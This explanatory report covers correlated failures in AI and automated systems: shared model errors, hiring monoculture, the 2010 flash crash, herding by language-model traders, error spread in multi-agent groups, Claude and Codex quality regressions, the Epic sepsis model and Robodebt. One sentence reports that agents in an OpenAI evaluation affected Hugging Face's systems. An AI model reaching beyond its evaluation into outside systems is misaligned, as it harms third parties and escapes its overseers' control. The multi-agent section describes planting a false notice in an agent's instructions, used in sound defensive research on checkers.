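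Faulty tests can also make AI systems appear to make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong, and traced some of the agreement to flaws in the test.

When two models make the same mistake, the damage to someone relying on both is the same whether the question was hard or the models share a flaw. The remedy depends on the cause. A model with different training may avoid a shared flaw, but answering a hard question takes a better model, more information or an expert.

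Strong models do not always make the same mistakes. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini scored best on a set of 62 questions, but their question-by-question results had a correlation of only 0.12. On balance, the larger studies suggest that stronger models make more similar mistakes on standard tests, but researchers have not settled how much of this similarity comes from the tests themselves.

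Even if stronger models' errors are more correlated, the models may fail together less often because they make fewer errors overall. If two models each have an error rate of 10% and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both fail on 3.7% of cases. If their successors have an error rate of 2% and a correlation of 0.6, both fail on 1.2%. However, a second model used to check the first would then catch only 39% of its errors, down from 63%.

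### When a better tool leaves everyone worse off

Monoculture can do harm even if nothing unusual goes wrong. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms, each hiring one person. Each firm can rank the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

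This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the argument. Two firms are hiring from a pool of one star and many ordinary candidates. A human evaluator ranks the star first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. Otherwise, the star ranks too low for either firm to reach. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the star, averaged over choosing first and choosing second.

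| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each has a 35% chance of hiring the star. If both had kept their human evaluators, each would have had a 37.5% chance. The algorithm is more accurate, but when it overlooks the star, both firms do. With two human evaluators, one may spot the star when the other doesn't. The two firms together do best when one uses the algorithm and the other uses a human evaluator, which gives the star an 85% chance of being hired.

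*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that in a more general version of the model, firms that choose their tools selfishly still achieve at least half the best possible total value. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg wrote the 2021 paper.) The guarantee requires that each ranking be more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. The loss has no upper bound if rankings can violate that condition without limit. The result is therefore least reassuring for a tool with a systematic bias against some candidates.

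### One shared model or several different ones

Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). They point out that if every firm uses one algorithm, its faults may be easier to find and remove. When firms use different algorithms, results depend on how those algorithms interact, so it is harder to tell which one caused an unfair outcome. A single model also lets its users share the cost of testing, and one correction can reach them all. But a faulty correction can also reach them all, unless the supplier releases it gradually.

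Hedden and Raghavan also question the fear that a shared algorithm will shut more people out. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will go without a job whether firms use one algorithm or 90. This argument holds when the number of jobs is fixed, but it is weaker for loans, where each bank may accept everyone above a certain score and an error shared by all the banks can get an applicant rejected everywhere.

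Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to select the top quarter of applicants for interviews, about 20% of applicants got no interview at any firm. If the firms had chosen applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. However, some of the applicants rejected by every firm may have been a poor fit for the job.

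When firms instead had a fixed number of posts to fill, sharing one model gave them the weakest hires of any arrangement using language models. But successful applicants got jobs they liked more, because they tended to receive several offers and could choose. Firms hired best when each used the newest model from a different company. Those models' errors were more alike than those of a random selection of models, but the models were accurate enough to make up for it.

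When models check claims, their accuracy can also matter more than their variety. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs of 15 openly available models and measured how often both accepted the same false claim, reading each verdict from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With a second way of reading the verdicts, shared errors did not fall.

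The two-system formula helps explain this. These models were wrong about 20% of the time, so if their errors were independent, both would fail on 4% of cases. With a correlation of 0.3, both fail on 8.8%. Halving the correlation reduces this to 6.4%, while halving the error rates reduces it to 3.7%. At an error rate of 1%, nearly all joint failures come from correlation. Variety is therefore most valuable among systems that are already accurate, and adding a weak model just because it is different is usually not worthwhile.

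The choice also depends on whether simultaneous failures do extra harm. Suppose ten hospitals use triage models that each fail on 1% of days. If they share one model, it fails at all ten hospitals on one day in 100. If they use ten models that fail independently, at least one hospital has a failure on about one day in ten, but all ten almost never have one at once. The average number of failures is the same in both cases.

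If neighbouring hospitals can take each other's patients, ten models are safer, because some hospitals will nearly always be working. If each failure does the same harm regardless of what happens elsewhere, variety brings no benefit. It is then worse if the ten models are less accurate or less well tested than the one they replace. (Markets add a further complication, since firms with similar models may all buy or sell at once.)

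Using different algorithms has another advantage when organisations are still learning what works. A single algorithm that always picks the option that looks best may never collect the data showing that it has underrated another. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, groups using separate algorithms identified the better of two options more often than one group sharing all its information. The researchers also found that a single algorithm combining many independent assessments could make better hires than separate firms. Such an algorithm would be expensive to build, and its advantage would be smaller if the assessments shared errors.

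An organisation that wants a second model should test the pair on its own cases instead of assuming that models from different brands will make different mistakes. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, depending on the pair and the dataset. That range is much larger than the difference between same-family and mixed-family pairs, which was about one percentage point.

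## What happens when AI systems react to one another?

Two automated systems form a feedback loop when each one's output becomes the other's input. The loop can make a small disturbance grow even if both systems work as intended.

Suppose two online shops sell the same rare book. Shop A's program always charges 10% more than shop B, and shop B's program always charges 2% less than shop A. Each round of updates raises both prices by 7.8% (1.10 × 0.98 = 1.078), so they more than double in ten rounds. Testing either program alone would not reveal this problem.

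Feedback can also stabilize a system. A trading program that buys when a price drops below its estimate of an asset's value counteracts the fall. Whether a market full of such programs is stable depends on how they respond to each other. The best-known example of instability came long before language models.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) presents their staff's findings.

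The main share indices were already down over 4% that afternoon. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that set the selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly that meant selling.

The fund's program would sell 900 contracts if 10,000 had changed hands in the previous minute, and 4,500 if 50,000 had. This rule works if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts it sold and soon tried to sell them on. They passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

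In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Few buyers wanted to keep the contracts, and the E-Mini's price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' timeline also shows the turning point at the pause.

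The pause applied only to the futures. Many firms' programs had stopped trading individual shares because prices were moving so sharply. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but so many stopping at once removed most of the buyers. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices more than 60% away from the price moments earlier, some at a penny or less. Most share prices had recovered by about 3 pm, and the exchanges later cancelled those trades.

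### Do language models follow the herd?

Language models could create a different kind of feedback by copying each other's trades. Economists call it herding when investors set aside their own information and follow the crowd, and it can be reasonable.

Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and its price stays at 50. Each trader can see what earlier traders did and gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The first two traders buy, which suggests that both had favorable hints. A third trader with an unfavorable hint can reason that it cancels out one of the favorable ones, which leaves a 70% chance that the asset is worth 100. The third trader therefore buys, and so does everyone afterwards, whatever their own hints, in what is called an information cascade. If the asset is worthless, there is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two hints were both wrong and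 set off a run of bad purchases.

In a Federal Reserve working paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) had four language models play a game of this kind and compared the results with an earlier experiment on 32 finance professionals in London. When the price adjusted fully to each trade, which makes it best to follow your own hint, the models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. When traders couldn't be sure there was any news about the asset, the rates were 97% for the models and 51% for the professionals. Cascades accounted for at most 9% of the models' decisions, compared with around 20% of the professionals'.

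The models herded less mainly because they ignored the information in other traders' decisions. In one session, four sales in a row had lowered the price to 15.52. Two of the AI traders chose to buy even if they received a bad hint, because the hint alone implied a value of 30. They did not consider that the four sellers probably had bad hints too.

This independence cost them money. In the version with uncertain news, following the crowd was the best choice in over a third of decisions, but the models never did it. Once told when herding would pay, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A financial firm that tunes a model for profit may therefore make it more likely to herd.

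Small changes in presentation could also cause mistakes. When the researchers used red for good news and green for bad, a quarter of all decisions were plainly wrong, including every decision by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. All four models are now old, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones.

Other experiments also found AI traders steadier than people. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested language models in a type of laboratory market where human traders tend to produce bubbles and crashes. The models mostly kept prices close to the asset's underlying value, both when all the traders used the same model and when different models competed.

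The type of AI also matters. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compared language models with Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error. Both acted as investors in a fund that might have to sell assets at a loss to repay anyone who left early, so each withdrawal gave the remaining investors more reason to leave.

When the fund could default, the Q-learning programs withdrew too often, even from a sound fund. After a rare loss, they learned to avoid staying, so they had little chance to learn that staying usually paid. Language models avoided this mistake by reasoning about expected returns. But when the right choice depended on what others would do, copies of a model with identical instructions formed different beliefs, and only some withdrew. Their decisions became more consistent when each copy received slightly different private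 information about the fund.

Some evidence suggests that AI traders can herd. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI traders, describes a simulation of up to 1,000 AI investors in which optimism spread and produced bubbles. It also cites evidence that models copy analysts' ratings when their instructions include them. The survey found no study that applied standard measures of herding to AI agents in live markets. Researchers are starting to collect suitable data, and *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) records the information each agent in a live market received before it traded.

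AI traders can also move together without copying anyone if their models make correlated errors. Hansen and Lee deliberately left this possibility out of their study. Their result is good evidence that ready-made models copied the crowd less than professionals did, but we can't tell from it whether a market full of similar models would be calmer.

### How one error spreads through a group of agents

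Companies also use groups of AI agents that cooperate on a task. One agent might plan the work, others carry it out and another review it, and each reads what the others write. The effects can reach outsiders. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation affected Hugging Face's systems.

A simple model from the study of epidemics shows when an error will spread. If each wrong output reaches k agents, and each of them passes the error on with probability p, then one wrong output leads on average to

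R = kp

new ones. Those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the total is

1 + R + R² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R).

The table shows what happens when each output reaches four agents.

| Chance that an agent passes the error on (p) | R | Average number of wrong outputs, including the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.20 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.24 | 0.96 | 25 |
| 0.30 | 1.2 | Can keep growing until the error has reached most of the group |

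A small rise in p can therefore have a large effect near R = 1. A group that has contained every error so far may stop doing so after someone adds a few connections or makes the agents slightly more trusting. These figures are averages, however, and even at R = 1.2, about 60% of errors would die out by chance if each agent acted independently. A few harmless errors therefore don't prove that a group is safe.

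In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how far errors spread in six widely used frameworks for building groups of agents. They gave one agent an outdated but plausible notice about a change of data source. In five of the six frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, and assigning an agent to review the work did not reliably stop the error from spreading.

This was a demanding test because the notice was part of the first agent's instructions, which agents tend to trust. When the researchers instead put a bare false claim in ordinary messages, it almost never reached the final result in most settings, but it usually did once they made it look credible.

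Their version of R also allows for agents that change their minds. In a group where every agent reads k others, it becomes

R = kβ ÷ δ,

where β is the chance in each round that one agent's error spreads to another that reads it, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the error. If agents always drop it after one round, δ is 1 and the formula reduces to R = kp. In a group where all the agents talked to each other, β was 0.37 and δ only 0.025. R would be about 15 even if each agent read just one other, because agents hardly ever dropped an error once they had adopted it.

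### Where the simple model breaks down

The formula R = kp assumes that an error starts with one agent. If all the agents read the same faulty document, they can go wrong together without passing the error to one another. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases using three Qwen models in six arrangements of agents. The agents answered questions that required facts from several documents. A factual error given to one agent reduced the group's accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. The same kind of error in the shared input reduced it by 16 to 27 points. The largest model was initially the most accurate, but its groups still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input.

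Repeated contact also raises the risk. If an agent has a 20% chance of adopting an error each time it sees one, and it sees the same error five times, the chance that it adopts it at some point is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

With four agents exposed in this way, R rises from 0.8 to about 2.7. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated contacts and shared causes of failure both shift the point at which errors start to multiply. Developers therefore have to estimate R for each deployment and can't infer it from a test of a single exchange.

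An error can also do harm when R is below 1. In a chain, each agent passes its work to just one other, so R cannot exceed 1. But if each agent has a 92% chance of passing an error on, the error has a 66% chance of surviving five handovers.

Agents can reject a false claim and later accept it again, which the simple formula leaves out. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) therefore treats hearing a false claim, repeating it and rejecting it as separate stages. An agent that has rejected the claim can become vulnerable to it again if the correction drops out of the agent's working record.

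### Structure and checks

How far an error spreads depends heavily on where it starts. Xie and colleagues tested two star-shaped groups, in which a central agent coordinates several workers. An error at the centre reached every agent in both groups. An error at one of the workers reached only 10% of agents on average in one group and 16% in the other, because the central agent blocked many of the workers' errors.

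Fewer connections between agents can limit how far an error spreads. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) took 500 questions that a group of agents had answered correctly and forced one agent to give a wrong answer. The group's answer changed most often when every agent could read every other agent's output. Reducing the connections to a single chain weakened the effect by up to 19%. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) compared three structures. The most resilient had one agent above two others that talked to each other. A faulty agent reduced that structure's performance by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for the other two structures.

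Researchers have not found one structure that is always safest. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical AI agents, cites tests in which decentralised groups withstood local errors and groups sharing a common pool of information were the most vulnerable. Xie and colleagues found that errors soon spread throughout decentralised groups too. Because the same connection can carry either an error or its correction, much depends on whether agents check what they receive.

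Removing all the connections creates another problem. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found no error correction among agents that worked independently. If a task has n separate parts and fails when any part is wrong, then

P(task fails) = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ,

where e is each agent's error rate. Ten agents that are each wrong 2% of the time will fail together on 18% of tasks. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) extends this to a coordinator that catches some of the errors. If it catches three-quarters of them, the failure rate drops to about 5%.

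Checks between agents can greatly reduce the spread of errors. In the faulty-agent experiments, letting agents challenge each other's work and adding an inspector to correct messages recovered up to 96.4% of the errors. Xie and colleagues built a checker that splits each message into separate claims, compares them with what the group has already confirmed, and sends false ones back for correction. Its fastest setting kept planted errors out of the final result in 89% of runs. The strictest setting raised that to 94% but used nearly three times as much text processing for each usable result. Having agents review their own work was effective only 32% of the time.

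The checker needed to be able to block messages or send them back. When it could only detect errors, the final result stayed clean in just 3.1% of runs, hardly better than the 2.2% with no checker. Correcting errors early also helped, since a correction at the second step came after about one round of contaminated work, compared with nearly four at the sixth.

It can be hard to know which agent to correct, because the one whose work has changed most may only be repeating a mistake it received. Yu and colleagues measured how each agent normally responds to faulty input and used this to separate new faults from inherited ones. Their method found the faulty agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for looking at which agents' work had changed. In groups with a deliberately disabled agent, restoring the instructions of only the agent the method picked raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to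 the 32% that a healthy group achieved.

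## Why can an AI system go wrong for weeks or years unnoticed?

An AI system can go wrong unnoticed because it keeps giving answers, and most of them are still good. A system that stops answering is much easier to catch. On 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to several Claude models began to fail. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), an entry on the company's status page, the problem started at 17:23 UTC, engineers were investigating by 17:29, and it lasted about two hours.

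Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two episodes in which faults made Claude's answers worse without causing errors, and the company took weeks to find the faults. Other failures have lasted for years because nobody could say what the right answers were or because officials ignored the people who could.

### Three hidden faults in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each type needs its own software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that entered this infrastructure in August 2025.

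The first problem began on 5 August. Anthropic's routing software mistakenly sent some ordinary requests to servers that the company was preparing for very long inputs, and those requests got worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers shared work among servers unintentionally misrouted many more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

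The second fault, a wrong setting on the servers with Google chips, began on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, so a user who asked a question in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. It could also put obvious errors into code.

The third fault was in a compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for Google's chips. A language model writes by scoring the possible next words and choosing among the most likely. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely word was sometimes left out of the candidates, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and, believing they had fixed the cause, removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which now sometimes produced completely wrong candidates. Whether the bug appeared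 depended on unrelated details, such as whether engineers had debugging tools running.

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks on a change and gives it to a small canary group first. Those checks missed all three faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began to complain in early August, but their complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. The reports were also inconsistent, because each fault had different symptoms on different hardware. Once the routing software sent a user to the wrong server, it tended to send that user's follow-up messages there too, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong.

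Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations that users have not submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the faulty answers. Staff did not open an investigation until late August, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, they did not immediately connect the jump with that day's change, which had seemed routine.

### Three product changes in 2026

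Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, explains a second wave of complaints about Claude Code (the company's coding agent) and two related products. The models were running normally, but Anthropic had made three changes to the software around them.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Long pauses had made the program look frozen, and in internal tests medium effort gave much shorter waits and slightly worse results. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people left it at medium. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team was still defending medium effort online as a "sweet spot" for most users shortly before the company restored the old default on 7 April.

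On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to speed up sessions that a user had left idle for more than an hour. It was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and trial use by staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took over a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. When they later showed the faulty change to two Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

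The last change, on 16 April, was an instruction for Claude to use no more than 25 words between actions and 100 in most final answers. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed instructions line by line and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the engineers withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

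Users had been gathering their own evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude was doing less research before it edited code. The symptoms were consistent with Anthropic's three causes, though the company did not confirm every claim. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the head of a security firm put the fall in code quality at 47%. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 3%, which measures the effect of one instruction on one evaluation.

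Nolan also reported that Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users suspected that the company had cut quality because it was short of computing power. Anthropic denied ever degrading its models on purpose, though Cherny had listed lower cost among the benefits of medium effort.

| Change | Start | Main fix or reversal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
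| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Unlikely words in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model | 9 to 18 |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Word limits | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

These times include the work of fixing each fault, so the detection lags were somewhat shorter. The 34-day case is different because Anthropic had made the change deliberately and took a month to accept that it was a mistake.

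In both episodes, users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. After the first, the company promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous testing of its live systems, and tools for investigating complaints without giving up users' privacy. These remedies mainly addressed the servers, but the 2026 faults arose in the product built on top of them, so testing the servers alone would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic then promised to have more staff use the exact public version, to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to release any change that might reduce intelligence gradually.

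OpenAI had similar trouble with Codex, its coding agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported on an investigation that followed weeks of complaints. The team found several small causes and no single large one. The small causes included slightly worse performance on older hardware and a bug that made answers switch language mid-sentence in under 0.25% of sessions.

The investigation missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer johnzfitch, traced it to a version of Codex released on 1 October 2025. A security measure was deleting the settings that tell some programs where to find fast mathematical software. Instead of crashing, programs run by Codex automatically used slower substitutes, which kept people's work going but hid the fault from them. One test calculation took 2.7 seconds instead of 0.24. The developer reported the cause on 8 January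 2026, and OpenAI accepted a fix the next day, 100 days after the faulty release.

### How many tests a small drop takes

Tests miss small declines partly because of chance. A model that solves 80% of tasks will score a little above or below 80% on any particular set of them, and a real decline has to stand out from this variation. Suppose engineers accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none and want an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. To detect a drop of δ in a success rate of p, they need roughly

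trials of each version = 15.7 × p(1 − p) ÷ δ².

The 15.7 comes from those two error limits. Because δ is squared, detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many trials. Detecting a drop of three percentage points from a success rate of 80% takes about 2,800 trials of each version, and detecting a drop of 0.4 points takes about 157,000.

A fault that affects few requests lowers the average success rate only slightly, even if it does great damage to those requests. Anthropic did not publish how much worse the answers to misrouted requests were, so the table uses an assumed drop in success rate from 80% to 30% on affected requests.

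| Share of requests affected | Drop in overall success rate | Trials of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.4 points | 157,000 |
| 6% | 3 points | 2,800 |
| 16% | 8 points | 390 |

On these assumptions, the routing fault became about 400 times easier to detect between 5 August and its worst hour. If engineers had known to compare misrouted requests with correctly routed ones, about a dozen of each might have been enough to detect it.

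Complaints may not reveal a fault that affects few answers. Suppose a service answers a million requests a day, and users complain about 0.1% of good answers and 1% of faulty ones. It normally gets 1,000 complaints a day. A fault in 0.8% of answers adds about 70, an increase that a busy day could also cause, whereas a fault in 16% adds over 1,400.

More testing also brings more false alarms. A team that runs 20 evaluations a day with a 5% false-positive rate will get about one false alarm a day when nothing has changed. Engineers who have chased many such alarms may reasonably dismiss the next one. And no number of trials will reveal a fault if the tests leave out the affected tasks or run on servers without it.

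### When nobody knows the right answer

Testers also need correct answers, known as ground truth, to compare with a system's outputs, but many services never get them. A bank, for example, finds out whether the people it lends to repay, but not whether the people it turned down would have.

Hospitals faced this problem with a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill quickly. Epic Systems, whose software more than half of American hospitals and health systems use, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The first independent test did not appear until 2021, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Researchers at the University of Michigan examined about 38,500 hospital stays and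 found that the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases at the alert level their hospital used.

They also measured how well it ranked patients by risk. The usual measure, the AUC, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

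Epic and a University of Michigan team defined sepsis differently when they evaluated Epic's prediction tool. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. A late alert can make a model look accurate without helping anyone. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that mattered little to patients.

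Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital system can train on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and did better than the old one at every site. False alarms remained common. With alerts set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

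In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations still used the old version, while 95 used the new one. The model's quality also varied greatly between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests that scored it anywhere from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital therefore could not use another hospital's result to tell whether its own patients were at risk.

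Even a careful test's result depends on which definition of sepsis it uses. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version on 198,494 visits in Massachusetts without showing clinicians its predictions. It scored 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 under three established definitions. When they counted only predictions made before doctors ordered a blood test often used for suspected sepsis, the 0.89 fell to 0.75.

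The definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used can also miss cases, because it counts a patient as having sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. If the model and the doctors both miss a case and nobody treats it, the data show a patient without sepsis and a correct prediction.

### When conditions change

A model can get worse without anyone altering it, because current conditions stop matching the data it learned from. Researchers call this drift. In medicine, treatments, patients and record-keeping habits can all change in a few years. Epic built its first sepsis model on records from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation, so the data was already old when the model was released.

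Drift is hard to detect because each step is small. Suppose a model with an 80% success rate loses 0.1 percentage points every week. By the formula above, detecting the drop from one week to the next would take about 2.5 million trials in each week. After a year the model has lost 5.2 points, and detecting that drop by comparing it with its original performance takes only about 930 trials of each. A team that always compares this month with last month may never find the decline.

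Changes in how people use a system can also cause drift. OpenAI found that a growing share of Codex sessions ran so long that the software had to summarise the conversation and start afresh. Its evaluations confirmed that accuracy fell with each summary. The average user's results could therefore get worse as long sessions became more common, even if the model and code stayed the same.

A system can also change the evidence people use to judge it. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Under the definition above, those orders help classify the patient as a sepsis case, which makes the alert look right. Wong and colleagues warned that this could have inflated their results, but they found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the new model arrived, which suggests the effect was small. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores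 and found no drift, but their study lasted less than six months.

### When people ignore the warnings

Harm is also easy to miss when it is spread across many people and each loses only a little. A payment system that underpaid a million people by $10 a fortnight would withhold $260 million a year, but few of them would appeal over $10. Only someone who saw all the cases together would notice the pattern.

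Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed a very large number of people, often severely. The government used it from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments from people it thought had under-reported their earnings. The scheme was a simple automated rule with no machine learning. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation into six people connected with the scheme, describes how it worked. The system divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly among the 26 fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

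Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, correctly reporting no income. The system averaged the yearly total of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight and treated the claimant as having hidden income. Claimants who could not prove otherwise, sometimes for work done years earlier, got a demand for repayment. An expert witness wrote in The Conversation that averaging was particularly unlikely to be accurate for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

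The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, Mortgage Business reported. It collected over A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023). A public inquiry later heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

Each person saw one letter about one debt and might have wondered whether the mistake was their own. But lawyers had advised the Department of Social Services in November 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

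By the end of 2016, critics were attacking the scheme in public. The government paused it in January 2017. That April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government bodies, concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the government then resumed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one official intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the 2015 proposal. It cleared the other four people it investigated.

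Tribunals also ruled against averaging in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The scheme continued until late 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process broke the law and the Federal Court ruled against it.

Robodebt therefore lasted for a different reason from the Claude faults or the weak sepsis model. The government had the crucial warning before it sent the first letter, so a better monitoring system would have added little. Many of the 57 recommendations made by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concern how officials respond to warnings. It recommended that budget proposals include any legal advice about whether they needed a change in the law, and that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. For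 automated decisions, it recommended a clear route to review, published rules that outside experts could examine, and a body with the power to audit such decisions.

Most cases probably lie between these extremes. Claude's users reported a real decline weeks before Anthropic could explain it, and somebody had to decide whether to believe them. A separate difficulty is that staff who rely on an AI system may lose the skill to recognise its errors.

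### When outputs become training data

A system that learns from the results of its own decisions can confirm its own mistakes. Suppose two districts have equal rates of tax fraud, and a model wrongly sends 60 of 100 inspectors to the first. If each inspector has a 10% chance of finding fraud, they will find six cases there and four in the other district. A new model trained on those ten cases will again send 60% of the inspectors to the first district, and its predictions will appear correct year after year.

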